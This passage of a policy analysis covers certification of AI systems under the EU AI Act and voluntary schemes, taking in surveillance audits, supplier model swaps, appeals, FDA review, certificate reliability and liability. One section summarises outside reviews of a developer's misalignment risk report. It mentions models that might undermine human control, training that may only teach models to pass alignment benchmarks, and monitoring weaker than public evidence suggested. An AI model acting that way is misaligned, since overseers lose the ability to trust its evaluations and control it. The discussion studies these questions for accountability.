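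The European Commission found that some notified bodies reviewed only a few documents when they renewed device certificates, while others nearly repeated the original assessment. Its new rules limit the renewal review to specified documents, including a list of all changes since the last certification, whether or not the manufacturer reported them. AI schemes should require the same list, because it reveals changes the certificate holder chose not to report. But reviewing documents alone seems too little for software that has been through 200 releases, and evaluators should test such software again.

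For software that changes weekly, a narrow plan of changes approved in advance is probably the best basis for keeping a certificate, because neither certifiers nor companies could manage a full examination every week. The certifier should check the plan's results against monitoring data and its own tests at least once a year, and examine any change outside the plan separately. As a last safeguard, the certificate would expire after three or four years.

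### Surveillance under Annex VII

While a certificate is valid, point 5 of Annex VII requires the notified body to carry out periodic audits and give the provider a report on each one. The provider must admit the auditors to the premises where it designs, develops and tests its systems, and share all necessary information. It must also tell the notified body before changing its quality management system or the list of AI systems covered by it.

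The audits are meant to check whether the company follows its approved quality management system. In Osborne Clarke's text, the notified body "may" also test the certified AI systems but does not have to. Point 5 also does not mention unannounced visits, which are part of surveillance under medical device law. A company could therefore pass every audit for four years without an outsider testing its current software.

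An auditor of the lobby version could pick ten past releases at random and ask why the company did not report them. The auditor could also take the software from a customer's server, in case it differs from the version in the company's test room, and try it with new volunteers. Owners of voluntary schemes should require such tests for software that changes often.

### Suspension, restriction and withdrawal

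If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the AI Act's requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault in time. Suspension is temporary, while withdrawal ends the certificate. A restriction narrows what the certificate covers, for instance to lobbies with good lighting. The notified body must choose a proportionate measure and give its reasons, and the provider can appeal.

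The notified body also sets the deadline for corrections, because the Act doesn't specify one. A month could be reasonable for supplying a missing signature. If the lobby version has begun to mistake visitors for banned people of the same ethnic group, even a week is a long time, and it would be safer to restrict or suspend the certificate while the company works on a fix.

The European Commission's text of Article 44 covers only systems that no longer meet the requirements. It gives no explicit ground for acting against a provider that refuses to admit auditors or hides changes while its system still meets them. Article 45 implies that notified bodies can suspend or withdraw approval of a quality management system, but does not specify when. The certification agreement should therefore list these breaches and their consequences.

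Customers may not find out that a certificate has been suspended. The notified body must inform its notifying authority and the other notified bodies, but Article 45 does not require it to tell the public. Providers of most Annex III systems have to keep their entries in the EU database up to date, but no required field records a suspension or restriction. A buyer could therefore find a copy of a suspended certificate there, see that it has two years left, and not learn of the suspension. Police and border systems are listed in a non-public section, which does not include certificate details. A voluntary scheme can do better by having the certifier, instead of the holder, update a public register on the day of the decision.

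Losing a certificate does not by itself stop customers from using a system they already have. The AI Act uses "withdrawal" for systems as well as certificates. Withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply, while a "recall" means getting it back from customers, taking it out of service or disabling it. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Market surveillance authorities can also order such measures. With software, the provider may be able to return every customer to the last compliant version within hours, but only if it has kept that version and everything the version depends on.

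### When the notified body stops work

A provider can also lose its certificate if its notified body stops doing assessments. A body that plans to stop must tell its customers at least a year in advance. Its certificates can remain valid for nine months after it stops, but only if another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility for the systems. The new body must complete a full assessment within those nine months.

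If an authority withdraws the body's designation, the body has ten days to inform its customers. Certificates it should never have issued get no grace period. The others can stay valid for nine months on two conditions. The national authority must confirm that the system poses no risk, and another notified body must take responsibility at once and complete its assessment within 12 months. The authority can extend the nine months three months at a time, by no more than 12 months in total. While notified bodies are scarce, the maker of the lobby version could struggle to get a replacement.

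### When a supplier replaces the model

Suppose the maker of the lobby version rents its matching model from a larger company. The software sends each face to the supplier's servers and gets back a score for how closely that face resembles each person on the banned list. A score above 0.80 triggers an alert. The supplier then replaces the model with a newer one under the same name.

The new model does better in the supplier's tests, but it gives slightly higher scores to everyone. At the old threshold of 0.80, it wrongly matches four in every million pairs of faces instead of one. A lobby that makes five million comparisons a day now gets about 20 false alerts instead of five.

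The company first has to notice that the supplier has replaced the model. If false alerts occur independently and average five a day, 20 in one day would happen by chance less than once in a million days. But if the average had risen only from five to six, the difference could take about three weeks to stand out from ordinary variation. A better method is to send the supplier the same 100 pairs of test photographs every morning. If an unchanged model always gives the same pair the same score, any difference in the scores shows that day that the model has been replaced.

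The company still has to act even though it did not choose the new model, because the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification does not depend on who makes the change. This change was unplanned, and it probably affects compliance because the system no longer achieves the accuracy stated in its documentation. Under Annex VII, the company, as the provider, must also inform the notified body if it "otherwise becomes aware" of such a change, so it can't wait for the next audit.

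The easiest solution would be to return to the old model, if the supplier still offers it. Otherwise, the company could raise the threshold until false alerts fall to five a day. But that could cause more misses, so the company would have to repeat the tests with volunteers. The notified body would then decide between a supplement and a new assessment. If the company couldn't restore the required accuracy by the deadline, the body would have to suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate.

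ETSI proposes that suppliers share their assessment results through a machine-readable interface, so that the maker of the final product can include them in its checks. This would help if a model failed its supplier's tests. In this example the model passed them, and the fault came from using the new model with the old threshold, a combination that only the maker of the lobby version could test.

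A contract that guarantees the company a fixed version of the model and notice before the supplier retires it would offer more protection. Ninety days' notice would be too short if the notified body took as long as medical device rules allow, because assessing the change and issuing a supplement could take 140 days. The company would also need time before that to test the new model. A small customer may not get such terms from a large supplier, and would then be safer using a model it can run on its own servers.

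## Appeals and complaints

If a notified body refuses to certify the lobby version, the maker can ask it to reconsider. If the body certifies it and guards later detain a visitor because the software mistook him for a banned person, he can write to the same body. He would normally be making a complaint, though, and the body would not have to reopen its decision to certify.

ISO/IEC 17000, quoted in *Complaints and Appeals* (2024), a policy of the large certifier Bureau Veritas, distinguishes appeals from complaints. An appeal is a request to reconsider a decision, made by whoever provides the object of the assessment or is that object. A complaint is any other expression of dissatisfaction with the assessor's activities that calls for a response, and anyone can make one. A software maker that objected to a six-month delay would be making a complaint, because a delay is not a decision about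 its software.

Some certifiers use the words differently. SAI Global's *Complaints and Appeals* defines an appeal as a complainant's request to review the outcome of a complaint. Under that definition, the detained visitor could also appeal, but only against the outcome of his complaint.

### What the standards require

ISO (2004) wrote common clauses on complaints and appeals for later standards, so the rules for product certifiers and management system certifiers are similar. Under both ISO/IEC 17065 and ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier needs a documented process for receiving, investigating and deciding appeals and complaints. It must acknowledge each one, gather the information it needs and record what it does. Someone who took no part in the disputed work must make or approve the decision. The certifier then formally notifies the appellant of the outcome. Under ISO/IEC 17065, it must also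 notify a complainant "whenever possible".

ISO/IEC 17065 bars anyone who worked for or advised the applicant in the previous two years from reviewing the case. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, certifiers must consider earlier similar appeals and may not discriminate against a company for appealing. That protection matters because the same certifier will probably audit the company again within a year. The rules for product certification in ISO/IEC 17065 may change soon, since DIN (2026) lists a final draft of a new version, with a public enquiry that ran until 28 October 2026.

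Neither standard sets a deadline in days, so certifiers choose their own. Bureau Veritas acknowledges complaints and appeals within five working days and aims to resolve a complaint within four weeks, with progress updates if it needs longer. In *Appeals and Complaints*, SIS Certifications promises to send the appellant a written decision within seven days after the appeals panel decides.

The people who review an appeal, like those who made the original decision, usually work for the certifier, which has a stake in the outcome. Reversing a refusal means admitting a mistake to the client and perhaps to the accreditation body, but it also keeps a paying customer. A certifier may therefore be too reluctant or too willing to reverse a refusal.

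### One sentence in the AI Act

In the European Commission's online text, Article 44(3) of the AI Act requires an appeal procedure "against decisions of the notified bodies, including on conformity certificates issued". The article contains nothing more on appeals, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the 2026 amendment left that sentence unchanged.

The Act does not specify who may appeal. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have opened the procedure to "parties having a legitimate interest" in the decision, which might have included the detained visitor or a competitor. The adopted text omits that phrase. It does not limit appeals to providers, but it gives no one else a clear right to appeal. Its mention of certificates already issued could support a wide reading, because outsiders have the most reason to contest those. But a provider might also contest its own certificate,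 for instance if the certificate excludes lobbies with dim lighting.

The Act also leaves open who hears the appeal. Article 44(3) requires only that a procedure "shall be available", whereas the 2021 proposal made member states responsible for ensuring that one existed. EU radio equipment law also gives member states this responsibility in its article *Appeal against decisions of notified bodies*, although that article does not say who can appeal. Under the wording of Article 44(3), a notified body could argue that its internal process is enough, while a provider could argue that it is entitled to a hearing by somebody outside the body.

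There is no deadline for filing an appeal or deciding it. A provider that needs a certificate can't sell its system while its appeal is pending, so a long delay may harm it nearly as much as losing the appeal.

The Act also does not specify whether a decision takes effect during the appeal. This makes little difference for a refusal, because the system has no certificate either way. But if an appeal puts a withdrawal on hold, customers may keep buying a system that has become unsafe, and if the withdrawal takes effect immediately, a company that did nothing wrong may lose months of sales. A notified body could instead suspend the certificate until the appeal ends and withdraw it only if the company loses.

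A refusal can also stay on record with other notified bodies after a provider wins its appeal. Under Article 45 of the EU AI Act, a notified body must tell the others about every certificate it refuses, but about certificates it issues only if they ask. The article doesn't require the body to wait for an appeal before reporting a refusal, or to correct the report if the appeal succeeds. A provider that wins should therefore ask the body to send a correction to everyone it told.

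### Beyond the certification body

A company that loses an appeal to its certifier may be able to go to the scheme owner. Sedex, an organisation for responsible supply chains, offers this for its audits of working conditions. In the process Bureau Veritas describes for these audits, a site manager who rejects a finding at the closing meeting writes the reasons in a "dispute box" on the auditor's form. Specialists who had no role in the audit then decide whether to keep the finding, remove it or reduce it to an observation, and another person approves their decision. If the site still disagrees, Sedex hears both sides and makes the final decision.

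AI certification schemes could also use a dispute box. For example, an engineer who thinks the evaluators have mounted a camera too high could record the objection the same day, while the height can still be measured.

A complaint usually goes next to the body that supervises the certifier. For some seafood and forestry labels, Bureau Veritas lets complainants go to ASI, the schemes' accreditation body, and then to the scheme owner. National accreditation bodies also accept complaints. The *Complaints Handling Process* (2026) of JASANZ, the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand, follows ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for such bodies. India's accreditation body, NABCB, aims to resolve complaints within a month, according to its *Complaints Appeals Dispute Procedure* (2026). But it accepts appeals only from certifiers and laboratories contesting its own decisions, so an AI company could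 complain to NABCB about its certifier but could not appeal a refused certificate there.

An accreditation body that upholds a complaint can require the certifier to correct its procedure and may prompt it to reconsider the case, but the accreditation body does not normally issue the certificate itself. Under the AI Act, the notifying authority can investigate a notified body and restrict or withdraw its designation, but it does not normally issue certificates either. These actions may protect later applicants, but the company that complained could still be without a certificate.

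Courts are the last resort for a provider disputing a certification decision. The provider might sue a private notified body under their contract. If a public authority acted as the notified body, as for police systems, the provider would probably challenge it under administrative law. National law determines which court hears the case and how closely that court examines technical judgements. A lawsuit can easily last longer than a software version stays in use, so most disputes about AI certificates need to be resolved before they reach court.

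In voluntary schemes, the steps open to a company that wants to appeal or complain depend on how the scheme's owner has divided the roles. If a company seeks an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier, the rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1 cover its appeal, and an accreditation body oversees the certifier. Under AIUC-1, AIUC fills most of the roles, so a refused company could face the same organisation at three successive steps. Before signing, an applicant to any voluntary scheme should ask who would hear its appeal, and try to have the contract name an outsider to do so.

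The 2024 working draft of ISO/IEC 42007 suggested that scheme owners could add their own appeal and complaint rules to those in the general standards. ISO/IEC planned to adapt the appeals clause in ISO/IEC 17067, the general guidance for schemes, to AI. The adapted clause would need to cover retests and software version changes, which are likely to cause many of the disputes.

### Supervisory review by the US device regulator

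The US Food and Drug Administration decides on medical devices itself, so a company that disagrees with a decision asks for review higher up in the same agency. Congress set deadlines for these reviews in 2012, and FDA's *Internal Agency Review of Decisions* (2019) added them to the agency's regulations.

The deadlines apply to a fixed list of "significant decisions". These include whether a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which is the usual route to sale, and whether to approve a higher-risk device. The steps are:

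1. The request must reach the agency within 30 days of the decision, or it is not eligible for review.
2. It goes at least one level above the person who made the decision.
3. If the requester does not want a meeting, the agency must decide within 45 days.
4. If the requester wants a meeting or a call, the agency must schedule it within 30 days and decide within another 30.
5. The requester can take the case further up, one level at a time. Skipping a level requires the agency's consent, which it may give if, for example, there is an imminent risk to public health.

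The deadlines for answering do not apply if the agency refers the case to outside experts. The FDA Commissioner's office, which is above the device centre, may review the case, and its supervisors decide how extensive the review is. The federal rule *Court review of final administrative action; exhaustion of administrative remedies* (eCFR, 2026) then covers review by a court.

Reviewers work from the existing file. If the company submits new information, the case goes back to the lower level for re-evaluation. This stops a company from keeping its best evidence for the appeal, and it spares senior officials from evaluating data that their specialists have never seen. It also takes time, because the company may have to go through each level of appeal again.

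The FDA is less strict than the ISO/IEC standards about who can review a dispute. A supervisor who has already dealt with the dispute may still be allowed to review it, although substantial involvement can be a reason to move the review to a higher level of management.

For other decisions, requesters have 60 days to file, but the FDA has no deadline for answering. This group includes De Novo requests, the route for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the market, so the makers of some of the most novel AI devices have no set date by which they must receive an answer. A commenter asked the FDA to add De Novo requests to the list of significant decisions, and the agency replied that Congress had not included them.

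| Procedure | Who can start it | Deadline for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal under Article 44(3) of the AI Act | Not specified | None |
| Complaint to Bureau Veritas | Anyone | Four weeks, with updates if it takes longer |
| Appeal over a Sedex audit by Bureau Veritas | The supplier or client | 30 days |
| FDA review of a significant decision | Any person | 45 days, or up to 60 with a meeting |
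| FDA review of another device decision | Any interested person | None |

### Who can contest a certificate that should not exist

The FDA's list includes approvals as well as refusals, and "any person" may request review. A patient group could therefore contest the approval of a device, but the 30 days will usually have passed before the device harms anyone. The agency also gives only the applicant its detailed summary of the reasons, including any internal disagreements. Competitors who follow new approvals closely probably benefit more from the wide access than patients do.

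In most certification schemes, a refused applicant can appeal, but people on whom others use the system can only complain. This arrangement corrects wrongful refusals but can add wrongful certificates. For example, if evaluators assess 80 sound systems and 20 unsound ones and get one in ten of each kind wrong, they refuse eight sound systems and certify two unsound ones. Suppose all 26 refused applicants appeal, and the appeal panel also gets one case in ten wrong, independently of the evaluators. Wrongful refusals fall from eight to about one, but wrongful certificates rise from two to about four, because the panel approves nearly two of the 18 unsound systems that were refused and isn't asked to review the two already certified.

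One-sided appeals also give evaluators a reason to be lenient. An evaluator who refuses a system may have to defend every step to a panel, while one who passes it probably never will. The certifier already has a reason to be lenient because the applicant pays it.

Complaints are a weak counterweight, partly because complainants may lack the evidence they need. PwC Australia's *Appeals and complaints* (2019) requires objective evidence for each element of an appeal or complaint. The maker of the lobby version has the test report, but the detained visitor has probably never seen the score that triggered the alert. Bureau Veritas treats unsubstantiated or anonymous objections as comments and addresses them at the next audit, which could be months away. The privacy seal company TRUSTe received more than 3,000 complaints without acting on them.

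There are good reasons not to give everybody a full right of appeal. A competitor could appeal just to delay a rival's launch. The evaluation file contains trade secrets, which an outsider would need to see to argue the case properly. Providers and their customers also need to know at some point that a certificate is final. Finally, affected people usually have new evidence from actual use, which calls for a new investigation of the system rather than a review of the old file.

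In the EU, anyone with reason to think someone has broken the AI Act can also complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority can order a company to correct a system or take it off the market, which may help the person complaining more than withdrawing the certificate. This is the best argument against wider rights of appeal, but it depends on whether the authority has time to investigate. Complaining to the authority also does not help when the requirement at issue comes from a voluntary scheme and goes beyond the law.

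A narrower right to a review would avoid most of these problems. People affected by a certified system, and organisations that represent them, could ask for a review if they describe a specific failure. The certifier would have to get the relevant logs from the certificate holder, so complainants would not need to supply them. An independent reviewer would read the confidential file and publish a reasoned answer that leaves out confidential information. The certificate would stay valid during the review unless there were signs of serious harm. Weak cases would create some extra work, which seems acceptable for systems that can get people detained or turned down for jobs.

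### Choices in designing an appeal procedure

An applicant may appeal on the grounds that the certifier got a fact wrong, broke its own procedure or judged the evidence badly. An appeal panel can usually settle disputes about facts and procedure from the records, but disputes about judgement are harder. If the panel substitutes its own view each time, every refused applicant gets a second opinion, and some will pass by luck. But a panel that never reviews judgement can't correct an evaluator who reads a vague criterion unreasonably. The panel could overrule the evaluator's reading only when it was unreasonable or differed from earlier decisions without explanation. The certifier would then have to keep those decisions in a form that the panel can search.

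The FDA's rule suits AI well, provided the scheme distinguishes new evidence from a new system. A test report that the evaluators overlooked is evidence about the software they refused to certify, but a retrained model is different software, even under the same name, and should go in a new application.

An appeals panel should order new tests only if the old ones were faulty, because repeating a valid test gives the applicant another chance to pass by luck. The panel should set the number of tests and the pass mark before anyone sees the new results.

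A fee for appeals discourages hopeless ones, but it also deters small companies with good ones. The certifier can refund the fee when an appeal succeeds, and should pay for any tests that its own error made necessary. Affected people should be able to complain for free, since they did not choose to deal with the certifier.

Bureau Veritas decides together with the complainant and the client whether to publish a complaint, and it needs formal authorisation from both, so a client can block publication of a complaint about itself. The policy makes an exception if secrecy could affect others, for example when a defect could kill or injure people. A scheme owner could avoid most of the conflict over publication by publishing every outcome without names, along with the grounds and the time taken. Readers could then see if a certifier had rejected 40 appeals in a row, and ask whether its evaluators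 were very good or its reviewers were too loyal to them.

### A refusal and its remedy

On 1 September 2027, a notified body refuses to certify the lobby version. The company had itself proposed the criterion, which required the software to recognise at least 95% of banned visitors wearing caps. Evaluators had 200 volunteers in caps walk past four cameras, 50 at each, and the software recognised 184 of them, or 92%.

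The company's contract with the notified body copies the FDA's deadlines, so it has 30 days to appeal. It files on 15 September and raises three points:

- One camera hung four metres above the floor, although the instructions for use set a maximum of three. Nine of the 16 misses happened there.
- A 5% limit on misses is too strict for people in caps.
- Version 2.5, which the company finished in August, misses only 3%.

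The panel consists of an outside biometrics expert and two of the body's staff who had no part in the case. It rejects the second point because the company chose the limit and justified it in its application. It also rejects the third, because the evaluators examined version 2.4. To get a certificate for version 2.5, the company has to submit that version.

The first point alleges an error of fact, and photographs of the test site confirm it. Without the badly placed camera, the software missed seven of 150 people, or 4.7%, which is within the limit. But the panel shouldn't grant the certificate on that basis alone. The company looked for faults only where the results hurt it, and discarding tests after seeing the results almost always favours whoever chooses which ones to discard. The panel therefore also checks the other three cameras and finds that they hung at permitted heights.

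On 30 October, the last day allowed, the panel sets the refusal aside and orders 50 new walks past the fourth camera at the correct height, with volunteers neither side has used before. It fixes the pass mark in advance. The software may miss at most three more people, which, added to the seven valid misses, makes ten in 200, or 5%.

The software misses two, so the total is nine in 200, or 4.5%. This is not strong proof, because software that really missed 8% of people at that camera would still have about a 43% chance of missing three or fewer in 50 walks. But the repeat restores the test that both sides accepted at the start, and it would be unfair to demand more of the company because it appealed. If the notified body wants firmer evidence, it should plan larger tests for all its applicants.

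The notified body issues the certificate on 22 November, ten days before the rules apply, on condition that customers hang the cameras no higher than three metres. It refunds the appeal fee, pays for the new walks and sends a correction to the notifying authority and the other notified bodies it had told about the refusal. It also adds camera height to its evaluators' checklist and checks its earlier cases, including those where the applicant passed, for the same mistake.

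## What a certificate lets others conclude

Once the lobby version is certified, a hospital will use the certificate in deciding whether to buy the software, an insurer in deciding what to charge for covering it and, if someone gets hurt, a judge in deciding whether its maker was careful. According to a note in the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, which ISO/IEC repeat in their 2024 working draft for AI schemes, a certificate conveys assurance that the requirements have been fulfilled, but this assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

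The words "of itself" leave room for others to add such guarantees. The hospital can make the certificate a condition of its purchase contract, and a legislature can give it legal effects. The drafters planned to ask scheme owners to decide early what their certificates are for and how laws or contracts may refer to them. People read certificates in at least four ways:

- A certificate shows only that the system met stated requirements on a certain date.
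- It signals that the system is safe.
- It helps buyers compare products.
- It should protect its holder in court.

### Stated requirements on a certain date

The best argument for the narrowest reading of a certificate is that it claims only what the evaluators checked. They tested version 2.4 of the lobby software, with cameras mounted no higher than three metres. Anyone who draws conclusions about version 2.9, or about higher cameras, is adding an assumption. A narrow claim also makes the certifier easier to hold to account, because another laboratory can repeat the tests and show that the certifier was wrong.

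But the hospital wants software that will work next year, in its own lobby. To conclude that from the certificate, it has to assume that the software has not changed in any important way, that its lobby resembles the test lobbies, and that the requirements cover what it cares about. Surveillance and a good scope statement help with the first two assumptions, but the hospital has to check the requirements itself.

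Even the narrow claim can be false, because evaluators make mistakes. How often it is false depends on the applicants as well as the evaluators. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants have systems that meet the requirements. If the evaluators pass 95% of these, they certify 76 conforming systems. If they also wrongly pass 30% of the other 20, they certify six that do not conform. A certified system then has a 93% chance (76/82) of conforming.

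If only half of the applicants conform, the same evaluators certify 47.5 conforming systems and 15 others on average, and the probability falls to 76%. In general, if a is the share of applicants that conform, s the share of those that pass, and f the share of the others that pass, the probability is

as / (as + (1 − a)f)

The table keeps s at 95%.

| Applicants that conform | Certified systems that conform if f is 30% | Certified systems that conform if f is 5% |
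|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 99% |
| 50% | 76% | 95% |
| 20% | 44% | 83% |

How far to trust a certificate depends on who applies for it as well as on the certifier's skill. If a scheme mainly attracts companies with something to hide, as some website privacy seals seem to have done, most of its certificates could be wrong even if its evaluators pass 95% of good systems (an invented figure, for illustration).

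A buyer rarely knows any of these rates, but the scheme owner can directly estimate the probability that a system conformed when it passed by re-examining certified systems chosen at random. If accurate re-tests of 100 such systems showed that seven did not conform when the evaluators passed them, buyers could start from an estimate of about 93% without knowing anything about the applicants. Schemes should publish this figure.

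### The certificate as a sign of safety

People who walk through the lobby can't read the technical documentation, and most buyers would not understand it. For them, the certificate may be the only independent evidence available. The AI Act's requirements are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so it is reasonable to conclude that a system that meets them is less likely to cause harm than one that does not.

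A certificate is weaker evidence that a system is safe enough than that it meets the requirements, because inferring safety takes two uncertain steps: from certificate to conformity, and from conformity to safety. Suppose that 90% of systems that meet the requirements are safe enough for the hospital's lobby, compared with 40% of those that do not. If 80% of applicants' systems conform, 80% of all applicants' systems are safe enough. Among certified systems, about 93% conform and about 86% are safe enough. The certificate raises the chance of conformity by 13 percentage points but the chance of adequate safety by only about six.

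This reading works best where people have long experience of what goes wrong and can write requirements to prevent it, and worst for the most capable general-purpose models. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether such models might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on them. Companies also don't usually make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra thinks verification and auditing are valuable aims for outside groups, but worries that people are discussing them before the science is ready.

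A certifier could still confirm that a model had passed a named set of benchmarks, but if Cotra is right, nobody could say how much safer passing them made the model.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A recent outside review shows how much a single verdict can leave out. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks its Claude models posed as of 15 July. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

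METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's Risk Report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR was not certifying anything, but like a certifier, it had to decide whether the evidence supported a stated conclusion. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. A certificate that recorded only the verdict might have read "low risk, independently confirmed", which would not tell readers that the verdict was a best guess.

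METR's reviewers agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A more capable model could therefore invalidate their verdict even if the safeguards stayed the same. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

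The conclusion under review also combined many separate judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight main claims behind it, held with different degrees of confidence. It considers the models "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and considers severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. An outsider could accept the overall rating and still reject one of these claims. Because individual claims can be certified, a scheme could report on each one separately.

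Readers also need to know how the reviewers worked. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor edits after feedback but changed no conclusions. Still, a company that can veto reviews may let the public see only those it finds acceptable. Certifiers should therefore disclose such terms, as METR did.

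A later review had more access. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and a private version of the report for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The review examined the risk that models could greatly speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the same kind of risk.

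None of these verdicts covered biological weapons, which The Next Web considered the most serious matter in the August report. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build such weapons. According to the article, the company left these filters off for about 133 million chats by contractors over eleven months ending in April 2026. Someone who took METR's agreement on misalignment as a finding that Anthropic's models were safe would have missed this.

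For models like these, a certificate that gives only a verdict is close to useless. It should at least state the main reason for the conclusion, how confident the evaluators are, and what would make the certificate lapse. If a model passes only because it can't do something dangerous, the certificate should lapse when the developer releases a model that might be able to do it.

### How people read AI labels

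Most people will see only a logo. In one of the first studies of such labels, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. Labels increased participants' trust in AI and their willingness to use it, more so for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. In the interviews, people thought a label could ease their worries about privacy and data protection, but it was harder for a label to address worries about how well the AI performed.

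That result is awkward for schemes that certify accuracy. It is also dated, because the study appeared only months after ChatGPT, and many people have since formed opinions of AI from daily use.

*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a later online experiment with more than 400 people, which found a weaker effect. The seals generally did not increase trust in the AI system, except among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted someone to verify the system itself, but verification seals were the kind they understood least.

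*A consumer perspective of AI certification* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2024) reports an online experiment in which consumers approved most of government certifiers, followed by non-profits and then commercial certifiers. Many AI certifiers are private companies unknown to the public. This preference puts them at a disadvantage and could tempt them to design seals that look official.

All three studies measured trust or approval, not whether labels lead people to better systems. If a label raises trust in a good system and a bad one equally, it makes the users of the bad one worse off. To test whether labels improve people's choices, researchers would have to offer them systems of known quality, some with deserved labels and some without, and see which systems they choose.

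Scheme owners can run a simpler test before launching a label. They could show the label to 200 people and ask whether the lobby version's certificate means that the software never makes mistakes, that the government recommends it, or that it works with any camera. If many people say yes, the label is misleading even if every word on it is true.

### Comparing products

A hospital with six bids for lobby software can't test all of them. If one scheme has examined all six against the same requirements, the hospital can use the results to compare them, and makers have a reason to improve what the scheme measures. This is the strongest case for using certificates to compare products. According to ISO/IEC, the coming edition of ISO/IEC 17067, the general standard for certification schemes, lists comparability and reproducibility of results among its principles.

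Certified and uncertified products often differ less than buyers expect. Suppose that 1,000 products are on the market, 80% of them meet the requirements, and only 100 makers apply for a certificate. If the applicants' products conform at the same rate as the market, evaluators with the error rates used earlier certify 82 products, of which 93% conform. Of the 918 products without a certificate, 724 (79%) conform, almost the same share as in the whole market, because nearly all of their makers never applied. A buyer should therefore count a certificate in a product's favour, but hardly count the lack of one against it.

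If every lobby system on sale must have a certificate, the requirement keeps some bad products off the market but can't help the hospital choose among the rest. Levels can help if buyers know what the levels measure, and published results from the same test lobby would help more. The hospital should still check the dates, because a product certified three years ago may have faced an easier test.

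### Presumption of conformity and product liability

Under the AI Act, a system that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to conform only to the requirements the standard covers. If a standard for biometric accuracy existed and the lobby version met it, an authority that doubted the software's accuracy would have to show what was wrong.

The presumption of conformity comes from meeting a harmonised standard, and a certificate is only evidence that the provider has done so. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so the screening company's management certificate may help in sales talks but gives its software no presumption of conformity.

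An authority can rebut the presumption with evidence, and it can also act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The same limits apply to the CE marking, which the provider puts on its own product to declare that the product meets EU requirements. The marking lets the product circulate in the EU, but it is not a mark of quality.

CE marking also does not protect the maker from product liability. A new EU directive on such liability expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Suppose guards act on a false alert and a visitor breaks his wrist in the struggle. To get compensation from the software maker, he generally has to prove that the software was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

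Safety rules help the injured person more than they help the software's maker. If the injured person shows that the software broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court presumes that the software was defective. If the software met every requirement, the court takes that into account but can still find a defect. Complying with a legal requirement is a defence only if the compliance itself caused the defect.

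The directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and some lost data. It does not cover missing out on a job, so an applicant whom the screening software unfairly rejected would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination. A fairness certificate could be evidence for the defence there too, but it would not show that the software treated that particular applicant lawfully.

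### The Schmitt case and the certifier's own liability

An injured person may also want to sue the certifier, especially if the manufacturer cannot pay. Elisabeth Schmitt received breast implants in Germany in 2008. The French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), had filled its implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved material. Schmitt had hers removed in 2012 and, because PIP was insolvent, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had assessed the manufacturer's quality system.

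TÜV Rheinland had made eight visits to the manufacturer between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced. Schmitt argued that it would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law on medical devices required.

In February 2017, the Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that one with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies take part in the procedure in order to protect the people who will use the devices. Whether those people can claim compensation from a careless notified body depends on national law, which must not make such claims practically impossible.

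Schmitt lost when her case returned to the German courts, but a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent in its work for the same manufacturer. So a certificate does not guarantee that the certifier will pay for a failure, and patients with the same implants can get different rulings in different countries.

The ruling concerned an older medical device law, and courts have yet to decide how much of the ruling applies to the AI Act. Its reasoning could apply, since the Act also uses notified bodies to protect health and safety. If it does, complaints would matter more than they seem to, because a notified body that had received ten reports of the lobby version mistaking visitors for banned people could hardly argue that it had no reason to investigate. The Act also requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, unless the state bears the liability.

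### California's attempt to reward certification

In the United States, some people have proposed giving certified companies legal protection. The best-known attempt is California's Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. An early version would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. The table shows how later versions reduced the protection.

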